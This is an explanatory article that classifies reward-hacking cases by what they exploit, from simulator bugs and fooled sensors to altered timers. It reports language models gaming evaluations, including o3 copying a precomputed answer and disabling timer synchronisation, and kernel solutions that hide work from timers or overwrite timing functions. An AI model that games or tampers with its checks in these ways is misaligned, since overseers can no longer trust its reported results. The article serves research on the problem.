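# Reward hacking cases classified by what they exploited: simulators, sensors, evaluators, human raters and training code

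## What is reward hacking, and which boundaries can a solution cross?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, without achieving what they wanted. Many researchers call it specification gaming. They have reported it in simulated robots, programs that play video games and evolved electronic circuits, and since late 2024, often in language models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation function.

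Most cases come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent (the system in training) takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that earns a positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Over many attempts, the policy drifts toward whatever collects the most reward in the long run. Developers now train language models this way too, after the models first learn from internet text.

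The algorithm optimises only the reward it is given, and that reward is nearly always a stand-in for what people want. Suppose a robot's owners want a clean, tidy house, and its designers reward it for reducing visible clutter. The robot can then earn reward by hiding things under the tables. The tidy house is the intended goal and the clutter measure is the proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes the goal as r\*(x, y), the true worth of output y in situation x, and the proxy as r̃(x, y). It calls the difference, Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y), the proxy gap. Nobody can observe r\* directly, so the gap is more a concept than a measurable quantity. Early in training, r\* and r̃ usually rise together. Strong optimisation then pushes the system toward unusual outputs, where the proxy was never very accurate.

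### When is a proxy hackable?

A gap does no harm by itself. A proxy that always read two points low would still rank every behaviour correctly, and training would still find the best one. Trouble starts when proxy and goal disagree about the ranking, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built the first formal definition on that disagreement. (The conference version carries the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.) Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) its expected total under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set Π of policies, if Π contains policies π and π′ such that

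J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy J₁ is hackable with respect to a goal J₂ if at least one change of policy within the set Π raises J₁ and lowers J₂. If Π contains no such pair of policies, the two functions are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room has a true value of 1. If the designers reward only the attic and bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because the robot can never raise its proxy reward by doing something worse. If they reward only the attic, a clean attic (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2). Coarse weights can cause the same problem as missing ones. If the rooms' true values are instead 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that gives 1 per room scores a clean attic and bedroom (proxy 2, true value 2.5) higher than a clean kitchen (proxy 1,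 true value 3).

The proxy in this example is safe only because the robot has so few options. If the robot can also act at random, it can clean the attic on half of all days, which earns 0.5 on the proxy and has a true value of 0.5. Cleaning the kitchen every day earns 0 on the proxy but has a true value of 1, so the two rankings differ again. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. If two reward functions weight these visits even slightly differently, some small change of policy will raise one sum and lower the other. But for any finite set containing policies that behave differently, every reward function has some unhackable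 partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

That makes almost every realistic proxy hackable, but Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. Their condition also counts pairs of policies that no training run would ever come across. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) proposed a definition closer to ordinary usage. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy it was supposed to improve on. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this as J_r(π\*_r̃) < J_r(π_ref), where r is the true reward, π\*_r̃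 is the policy that is best for the proxy, and π_ref is the base policy.

Both definitions treat the proxy as a single finished function. A robot that exploits a bug in a physics engine and a chatbot that flatters the person grading it can therefore satisfy the same inequality, but an engineer needs to know which part of the system made the proxy diverge from the intended goal to fix either one.

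### The scoring process as a chain

An action affects the policy through several steps, and the designers make an assumption at each. Here s is the state of the world, a is the action, o is the sensor readings, r is the score, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its policy.

| Link | What happens | What the designers assume | Class of case if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
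| s′ = T(s, a) | The world responds to the action | The simulated world behaves like the one it stands for | Simulator |
| o = O(s′) | Sensors report the new state | The reading matches the state in the respects that matter | Sensor |
| r = G(o), with a program or trained model as G | An evaluator scores the reading | The score follows the rule they had in mind, whatever the reading | Evaluator |
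| r = G(o), with a person as G | A human rater scores the reading | The rater's verdict is the one a careful, informed person would give | Human rater |
| θ′ = U(θ, r) | Training code records the score and updates the model | The update uses the score that the evaluator gave, and the machinery stays as they built it | Training code |

Each assumption is a boundary that the designers expected any solution to respect. A case belongs to the class of the first link in the chain, starting from the action, where the assumption fails. The order matters because a false reading produces a false score, which in turn produces a bad update. Starting from the other end would make a sensor exploit look like a failure of everything downstream. If every assumption holds and the result is still not what anyone wanted, the scoring rule itself was wrong. Such a case is a flawed objective and belongs to none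 of the five classes. Other researchers classify cases differently. Wang and colleagues, for instance, use four levels that range from surface features of an answer to the environment around it.

The first link requires a simulator or a game, because physical reality cannot have bugs in this sense. A robot in a real kitchen can cross only the later boundaries.

In language model training, the evaluator G can be a scoring program, such as a set of unit tests for code or a checker for mathematical answers, or it can be a learned judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained using those predictions as its reward. In a variant, an AI system supplies the comparisons. When people supply them, their judgments reach the language model only through the reward model, so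 an exploit may lie in either the reward model or the raters. It lies in the reward model if that model gave a high score to an output the raters would have rejected, and in the raters if they would have wrongly approved the output themselves.

### An invented example

In this invented example, engineers want a robot arm to pick up an orange ball and put it in an open box, and they train it in simulation. At the end of each attempt, a simulated camera above the table takes a picture. A program finds the ball in the picture and awards one point if the ball is inside the outline of the box. The training code then logs the point and updates the policy.

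To exploit the simulator, the arm might slam the ball against the outside of the box. The physics engine moves objects in small time steps, and the ball is moving so fast that it is outside the wall at one step and inside it at the next, so the engine never detects a collision. The ball really is in the box in the simulation, so the picture is accurate and the point is correct. But T has failed, because a real ball can't pass through a wall.

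The arm exploits the sensor by lifting the ball and holding it still between the camera and the box, so that from above the ball appears inside the outline. The picture does not match the ball's actual position, even though the physics engine worked normally and the program scored the picture correctly.

The arm could exploit the scoring program by knocking the ball off the table. The picture would correctly show no ball on the table, but when the program finds no ball, it fills in the coordinates (0, 0). The box is in that corner of the picture, so the program would award a point. A learned judge would have different weaknesses. If most of the successful attempts in its training pictures ended with the gripper open above the box, the arm might score well just by holding that position.

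A person watching a video of each attempt could replace the program. Suppose the arm carries the ball over and lets go with a convincing downward movement, but the ball bounces off the rim and rolls away. The video shows the miss for only half a second, near the edge of the frame, and the rater, who has two hundred videos to get through, clicks "success".

In the exploit of the training code, an extreme motor command crashes the simulation before the evaluator runs. The logging code then records the crashed attempt with the last score in memory, so an arm that has succeeded once can keep getting that score by crashing the simulation on every later attempt.

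### CoastRunners and the flawed objective

The best-known case of reward hacking involved no malfunction. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would track this informal goal, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

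The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way down the track. On average, it scored about 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

In CoastRunners, the boat moved according to the game's ordinary rules, the game awarded its usual points for each target, and the agent received the score the game had awarded. A person who spent the race circling the lagoon would have earned those points too. One way to separate flawed objectives from exploits of an evaluator is to ask whether a perfect referee, who sees everything and applies the scoring rule exactly as the designers meant to write it, would award the same score. The referee would confirm the boat's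 score, so CoastRunners is a case of a flawed objective, while the invented example is an exploit of the evaluator because the referee would never give a point for a ball on the floor.

DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's points as a shaping reward, a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping makes hard tasks learnable, but it can change which behaviour is best unless it is potential-based. Roughly, this means that the reward for a move equals the change in some fixed measure of progress, so an agent that returns to where it started has gained nothing. Targets that reappear break this condition because the boat earns points again on every lap.

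Other cases that Dharna and colleagues collected show the same pattern. Winning the dungeon game NetHack is so rare that researchers train agents on the game's score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there indefinitely. In a StarCraft II benchmark, the designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to shields that recharge. The agents let the enemy recover and then attacked it again.

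The environment also played a part in these cases, because whether a scoring rule is flawed depends on where it is used. Dharna and colleagues point out that a CoastRunners track with no lagoon, or with targets in other places, would probably not have produced the circling at all. They divide reward hacking into flawed reward signals and insufficiently constrained environments, and call the boundary between the two "necessarily fuzzy". They have a good practical reason to keep the distinction, since designers usually fix the first by rewriting the reward and the second by repairing the environment.

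### Fooling and altering

A solution can cross a boundary by fooling a component, which means exploiting how it works without changing it, or by altering the component's code, data or state. All the exploits in the invented example fool a component. An arm that nudged the camera until the box filled the picture would instead be altering the sensor. A policy with access to the file system could rewrite the scoring program or change a 0 to a 1 in the log.

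*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) provides notation that makes the difference between fooling a sensor and altering it fairly exact. The sensors and the reward function have adjustable settings, Θ, so the observation is O(S; Θᴼ) and the reward is R(S; Θᴿ). An agent fools the sensor by reaching a state S for which O gives a misleading reading while Θᴼ is unchanged, and alters it by changing Θᴼ. In one example, an agent in a small grid world should bring diamonds, and not rocks, to a goal area, but certain floor tiles control how much each object is worth. The agent earns the most reward by stepping on the tiles until diamonds and rocks both count as +1 and then collecting everything.

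Everitt and colleagues call this reward tampering, which they define as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, as opposed to "gaming" a badly specified reward function. It includes altering any part of the reward process and some ways of fooling a sensor. For example, an agent that puts a picture in front of its own camera leaves the camera unchanged, but they count this as tampering because it disturbs the relation between the camera's reading and the features that matter for the task. Reward tampering occurs in several of the five classes, so it is not a separate class. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking and find the line between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state recorded its effects.

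The distinction between fooling an evaluator and altering it is harder to draw when the evaluator is a person. A rater who misses a ball rolling out of frame has been fooled. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to collect more likes. If this is true, the algorithm seems to have altered the evaluator, even though no code has changed.

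### Exploits in training and exploits in a test

People use "reward hacking" for two different events. In the first, a system exploits its reward during training, and the reward reinforces the exploit until it becomes part of the policy. The CoastRunners boat is a clear example. In the second, a model takes a shortcut on a task after its training has ended. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the first misspecified-reward exploitation and the second task gaming. Its examples of task gaming include a haiku about nature, written for a score based on syllables and nature words, that begins with the word "tree" five times in a row.

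The same chain describes both training and testing, except that a test has no update θ′ = U(θ, r). The last link in a test is only the system that runs it and records the result, which a model can also fool or alter.

The two events often go together, but either can happen alone. A chatbot may learn to flatter because its reward model favoured flattery, and then flatter users who have given it no task or score. Conversely, the essay cites models that learned to game tasks from documents about reward hacking, and task gaming that emerged in training even though the labels were perfect. It also mentions a more speculative route, in which sound training teaches a model to persist, and that persistence leads it to cheat when a task is too hard.

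METR, an organisation that tests AI models, notes in a footnote to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. It takes the cheating it saw as evidence that the models had learned to cheat for reward in training and carried the habit over to similar tasks. That is plausible, and perhaps the most likely explanation, but test results alone cannot confirm it, because that would require knowing what the training rewarded.

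Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, each made up of an earlier model and a version with further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning. In every pair the later model exploited its tasks more often, with relative increases of between 32 and 170 percent. The average rise was 301 percent on coding tasks and 43 percent on the rest, which fits with the heavy use of coding problems in training. The researchers say the later models may have practised similar exploits in training, or may have generalised from reasoning that involved no exploits. Part of the rise may also reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports a larger difference on another benchmark, with exploit rates of 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent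 for R1-Zero, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence about one model family and warns against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into a single rate.

Cases also differ in what the system could have known. The CoastRunners agent had no concept of a race, so it could not have known that its behavior was unintended. When METR showed o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, one of its own exploits and asked whether the plan matched the user's intention, o3 answered no ten times out of ten. That answer is troubling for anyone worried about how such a model will behave in use, but it matters less to someone who only wants a valid measurement. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in November 2025 that an evaluator should count a solution as cheating when it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that it did. The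 need for such a rule has grown since then. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

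## How have solutions exploited flaws in simulators?

A simulator enforces only the rules written into it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes how William Punch of Michigan State University helped a group of physicists look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and Punch supplied an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of candidate solutions and keeps the ones that score best. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. When the physicists asked why it had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" The physicists patched the model, but the next search violated another law, and they ended the collaboration.

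Nobody had noticed that a rule against stacking the atoms was missing, because no chemist would have proposed stacking them. A search algorithm tries things that no expert would, and it can exploit a flaw without representing it. If a random change lets a candidate gain a little from an error in the physics, that candidate scores slightly higher and survives, and further changes to it can gain more. Reinforcement learning selects actions in much the same way. During training, the policy comes to avoid errors that lower its score and to exploit more of those that raise it, so the finished policy tends to depend on the simulator being wrong in its favour.

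### Errors in the physics

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks and scored them on how well they moved. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which takes the speeds and forces at the start of each small time step and treats them as constant until the next. This approximation gets worse as movements get faster. According to Lehman and colleagues, some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

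A mass on a frictionless spring shows where the free energy comes from. A real one would keep constant energy, but each Euler step multiplies the simulated energy by 1 + ω²Δt², where ω is the angular frequency and Δt is the time step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a mass that takes about six seconds to go back and forth gains roughly 1 percent more energy in a second. A mass that goes back and forth five times a second has more than 5,000 times its initial energy after one second. An engineer who checked only the slow mass would probably conclude that the simulator was accurate.

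Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have very few cells, which made the steps so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells upward, and this added energy made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. To prevent this, Cheney's team increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

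Modern reinforcement learning agents also exploit simulator flaws. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. The arena held boxes and ramps that the agents could grab, drag and lock in place. Hiders earned +1 while the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers earned the opposite. For the first 40 percent of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team earned any reward.

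An early version of the hide-and-seek arena had no edge. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders picked up a wall and ran backward with it forever, staying out of sight behind it. This was more an omission than a bug, since the designers had not coded a limit that human players would take for granted. The designers then added walls around the arena and a penalty of −10 for any agent that strayed too far outside the play area.

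Once the arena had an edge, the hiders learned to build forts from boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in over ramps, so the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. This is now known as box surfing.

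A person standing on a box can't move it by pulling on it, because their feet push the box backward as hard as their hands pull it forward. In the simulation, a movement command applied a force to the agent whether or not it was touching the ground. An agent standing on a box could therefore grab it and move, taking the box along.

The reward did not reliably reveal these behaviors, because when two teams learn against each other, one team's score may rise only because the other is playing worse. Baker and colleagues also tracked how far objects moved, but box surfing raised that figure only slightly, so someone had to watch the games to notice it. The researchers left the exploit in, and the hiders eventually countered it by locking every box before building a fort, although teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time.

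The hiders also found that by pushing a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, they could force it through the wall, where no seeker could reach it. Packt Hub, a technology news site, also lists seekers that launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Baker and colleagues left the question of how to build environments without such behaviour to future research. Box surfing, which is one of the paper's six stages of play, was arguably a success for a study of how strategies emerge, but it would have been useless to anyone who hoped to train a robot this way.

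### Gaps between the wrapper and the game engine

Researchers who train agents on a commercial game usually put a wrapper, a layer of their own code, between the agent and the game. The research environment in *StarCraft II* (2017), for instance, includes a Python wrapper that defines what an agent can observe and which actions it can take. The game underneath still has all its other features, including some the researchers never meant to be part of the task.

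The StarCraft II benchmark whose agents farmed recharging shields also had this problem. Its task is a small battle in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the agents must learn to coordinate. In early experiments without the reward for damage, the agents' scores rose steadily. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team took this as a sign that training was going to plan. When the team looked at the units' behavior, it found that the agents had learned only to run out of the area where the wrapper controlled them. The game's quite competent built-in computer player then took over the units and fought the battle.

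The units did win, and the score recorded the win correctly. The wrapper's developers had assumed that the agents controlled everything the units did, but the code did not ensure this. The team fixed the exploit by changing the boundary logic so that the built-in player could no longer intervene. This is a less clear-cut simulator exploit than the twitching swimmers, because it broke no law of physics and the game itself had no bug.

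### Errors in a learned world model

Some simulators are world models, which are neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what will happen next. Developers can train a policy entirely on a world model's predictions. The model's rules are learned rather than written by hand, so nobody can read through them to look for gaps.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained a controller in a learned simulation of a scenario from the video game Doom, in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. The simulation was learned from 10,000 recorded games played with random actions. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. The controller,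 which had only 1,088 parameters, then trained on those predictions without playing the actual game.

In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the predicted monsters from shooting. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. These movements have no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller also received the prediction network's internal state, which is a bit like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This made it easier to find movements that changed the predictions in its favor.

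"World Models" made its simulator, a neural network, less predictable so that controllers would find its flaws harder to exploit. The network outputs a probability distribution over next frames, and a setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the draws from it are. The paper trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game over 100 runs.

| Temperature τ | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
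|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random actions survive for about 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did slightly worse than chance there. At a temperature of 0.10, the predicted monsters never shot, whatever the controller did, so it had no need to exploit anything and learned nothing. At 1.15, the learned model was harder than the game and the policy transferred well, though individual runs varied a great deal. The temperature with the highest score in the model had the lowest score in the real game, so Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find the setting that worked.

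More recent theory suggests that the problem is general. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adapts the definition of hackability that Skalse and colleagues proposed. A world model is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment, even though both use the same reward function and differ only in how they respond to actions. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies. It also finds that the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward over a finite set of policies have no equivalent for world models. Under a looser definition, however, planning in the model avoids exploitation within a certain number of steps, called the safe horizon. Limiting the number of steps makes sense because a world model takes its own predictions as input, so a small error at one step carries into the next.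 As with hackable rewards, training may not exploit a model even if it is exploitable.

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. They trained it inside a world model learned from 16.5 hours of video and motion data from the real robot. In one exploit, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the predicted box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed well away from the box, which slid toward it as if pulled by an "invisible force".

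Amigo and colleagues used these exploits to debug their model. They used reinforcement learning to find policies with suspiciously high returns and ran those policies on the real robot, where the box did not move. They then retrained the model on recordings of what had happened. Seven rounds of this added 4.4 hours of data. The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 attempts on the real robot, against 7 of 10 for a policy that imitated human demonstrations. They did not test a policy trained without the extra rounds, so it is unclear how much those rounds contributed.

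Few other accounts from 2025 or 2026 are as detailed. *PlayWorld* (2026), which also trains robot policies inside a learned video model, mentions that policies in several comparison runs partly collapsed into actions that earned high reward in the model but made no sense in reality. It recommends stopping training early, based on trials with the real robot.

### Does the policy work outside the simulator?

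Policies that depend on a simulator's errors usually fail in reality because the errors are not there. This gives developers a test that most other kinds of reward hacking lack. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) defines the sim-to-real gap of a policy as

G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π),

where ψ is the same performance measure taken in simulation and in reality. If the real game stands in for reality, Ha and Schmidhuber's controller has a gap of 1,893 at a temperature of 0.10 and −174 at 1.15.

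A policy can perform much worse on a real robot than in simulation without having exploited the simulator. Slightly wrong friction in the simulator can be enough to make a sensible way of walking fail in reality, so someone has to look at the behaviour to tell the difference. According to *Physical AI* (2026), policies for legged robots now routinely transfer without further training when the simulation varies its physics at random and includes a learned model of the motors. Varying the physics presumably helps because a trick that depends on one exact error stops working when the error changes. Tasks that involve contact, soft materials or vision usually still need some real data.

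Checking a simulator's accuracy is a poor substitute for running the policy outside it. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt a published world model of a four-legged robot and trained walking policies inside it. The policies fell in at most 0.2 percent of episodes in the world model's predictions, but in all 80 episodes in a conventional physics simulation. The recordings used to train the model contained 10,000 moments of walking and no falls, so the model had no examples of falling to learn from, and the policies had moved into situations far from any in the recordings. Singh also fine-tuned 18 copies of the original model on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's next movements more accurately than the original, yet 13 produced policies that failed to walk. Singh had no robot and tested the policies only in simulation, so the test itself had errors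 of its own.

Real trials can be expensive or dangerous. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that a policy that does well by exploiting a simulator's corner cases may endanger the robot and anyone near it. Researchers therefore often restrict a policy before running it on hardware, which is sensible but leaves the suspected exploit untested. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a robotic fish policy that, when given direct control of the motor, commanded a rapid oscillation that the motor could not reproduce. The researchers limited their policy to a few parameters of a swimming motion and never ran the unrestricted version on the fish.

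In 1997, Robert Feldt used a simulator to evolve software that would brake planes landing on an aircraft carrier. Lehman and colleagues relate that he expected a long search but got nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulated physics. The evolved software braked so violently that the value for the force grew too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing. The quick success exposed the flaw, and an exploit that took as long to evolve as a real solution might have raised no suspicion.

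A game may have no real-world counterpart in which to test a solution. Box surfing works every time in the arena where the seekers learned it, and the StarCraft II agents would have kept winning as long as the built-in player fought for them. People could not have detected either exploit from the scores, and found them only by watching the agents play.

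## How have solutions fooled sensors and other measurements?

In a sensor exploit, the evaluator applies the right rule to a false reading. A sensor here is anything that reports the state to the evaluator, such as a camera, a voltmeter, a timer or a line of code that checks which items a game character is carrying. These exploits also work in the physical world, because real instruments have blind spots. They can also mislead a person who relies on the instrument. For example, a robot claw seemed to be holding an object because it had placed itself between the object and the camera.

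### The oscillator that was a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted to do without capacitors. He gave the evolutionary algorithm ten transistors on a board of programmable switches, and the board could wire up and test each candidate as a physical circuit. The target frequency was 25,000 cycles per second.

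A converter turned the frequency of the circuit's output into a voltage, which the computer sampled 20 times at intervals of 100 microseconds. The score was

fitness = a + k (f_min / f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the average amplitude of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings, and k is a constant. The ratio f_min / f_max equals 1 when the frequency is perfectly steady. If f was 60 Hz or lower, the circuit scored only a. Layzell chose that limit to keep the 50 Hz hum of the British mains from passing as oscillation, so he had foreseen one kind of interference.

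Ten of Bird and Layzell's 20 runs produced real oscillators, all within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. They were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The 20 samples used for scoring covered only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were stable enough over that time to look like a steady oscillation. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with an extremely high resistance. Bird and Layzell confirmed the high resistance in many of these circuits by showing that the output voltage rose when they brought a hand close.

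Part of the score came from a flawed objective. Transistors almost never begin to oscillate by chance, so Layzell rewarded amplitude even when the output was noise, to give evolution somewhere to start. A circuit that amplified stray signals earned that part of its score under the rule as written. The rest depended on the measurement, which gave the same readings for 2 milliseconds of a stray signal as for 2 milliseconds of a real oscillator's output.

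### False readings in games

In the game NetHack, a character who eats certain things hallucinates, and the game then draws each monster as a randomly chosen creature. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents on a NetHack task that rewards them for reaching the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. An agent trained on this reward alone never found the Oracle and learned nothing, so the researchers added a second reward. They had Llama 2, a language model, compare pairs of the game's text messages, and they trained a reward function on its preferences, which favoured exploration and progress.

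With the two rewards combined, the agent succeeded in about 30 percent of games (Dharna and colleagues say 40 percent). No earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations. But when the researchers watched the agent play, they saw that it almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until a yellow mold appeared, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. The agent killed the mold and ate it. It then let another monster come close without attacking it, as it usually would. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the game eventually drew the monster as the Oracle, and the task ended in success.

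In *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, Pierluca D'Oro, who co-led the work, explains that the success check uses only the on-screen map and tests whether the Oracle's symbol is next to the agent's. This test works as long as the symbols are accurate. D'Oro calls the behavior wireheading, which means that an agent interferes with its own reward signal, because the agent acted on its own senses. Using only moves that the game allows, the agent changed the sensor's settings, Θᴼ in the notation of Everitt and colleagues, so that the same monster in the same place produced a different symbol.

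Neither reward produced this behavior by itself. The reward from the language model taught the agent to survive and fight, and an agent also rewarded for the Oracle could use those skills to reach the exploit. But when the researchers reworded the instructions to Llama 2 with little change in meaning, the new agent instead learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. They also built a version of the task that counts a success only if the agent is not hallucinating, and *Motif* still solved it, though less often.

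A Minecraft agent found a much easier way to produce a false reading. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), from OpenAI, trained a model to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of online videos, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. Making one takes many steps, so the agent earned a reward for each item it got along the way. A crafting table, which players need to make any pickaxe, earned 1 point, an iron pickaxe 4 and a diamond pickaxe 8.

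Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent learned to click on an item in the game's recipe book and close the inventory before the game had laid out the ingredients. The item then appeared in the inventory, although the agent had not made it or used up any ingredients. The reward function counted the item as obtained, but the agent could not use it, so a phantom crafting table was no help in making a pickaxe. This is a fooled measurement rather than a simulator exploit, even though the glitch is a bug in the game, because no working table existed even by the game's own rules and the reading of the game's state was therefore wrong.

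How much harm this did is unclear. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers suspected that phantom crafting was the main reason agents trained from the general imitation model failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. Yet *VPT* reports that an agent trained from that model learned every step up to mining iron ore and building furnaces, which it could not have done without real crafting tables. The paper attributes the agent's failure at the next step, smelting iron, to how rarely the imitation model would try it. The two accounts may describe different training runs.

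### Timers

Many tasks for language models reward speed, so the sensor is a timer. Engineers now train and test models on writing kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip (GPU), and score each kernel by how much faster it runs than a reference version. *CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a model this way with KernelBench, a set of 250 such tasks.

A GPU takes work from queues called streams and can process several at once. KernelBench's timer put a start marker on the main stream, called the model's program, put an end marker on the same stream, and then waited for the whole GPU to finish. The model learned to write programs that opened extra streams and did their work there. This left little or nothing on the main stream, so the GPU reached the end marker while the computation was still running. The computation finished during the final wait, so the answer was ready for the correctness check.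 In early training, 82 of the 250 programs used this trick, and the apparent overall speedup was 18-fold. The researchers corrected the timer by making the main stream wait for all the others before the end marker. Their final system had a mean speedup of 3.12.

GitHub users spotted another trick, in which the solution returned an object that only looked like an answer. The object stored the inputs and the operation to perform on them, and did the calculation when the correctness check tried to read the result, after timing had ended. The fix was to require solutions to return an ordinary block of numbers already stored in memory.

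These programs fooled the timer without changing its code, but others altered it. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of real-world GPU kernels, found that 3.3 percent of the submissions from its AI agents overwrote timing functions so that they reported falsely short times, while 2.5 percent hid work on streams that the timer did not record. Each exploit needs its own fix, because even if the timer waits for every stream, a program could still replace the function that reads the clock.

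METR's 2025 report on reward hacking in frontier models describes a case in which METR asked o3 to write a fast kernel. o3's code searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned it to pass the correctness test. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the GPU, so the timer could not measure the run accurately. Taking the answer was leakage and disabling the command altered a sensor, and either alone would have made the score meaningless.

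### The delusion box

The NetHack agent had little control over what it hallucinated, and had to survive until the game picked the Oracle at random. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau considered agents with complete control over their inputs in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). These agents are mathematical ideals that plan perfectly and have unlimited computation. Each agent receives its observations through a "delusion box", which it can program to turn any observation into any other. If the world sends o and the agent has chosen the program d, the agent receives d(o).

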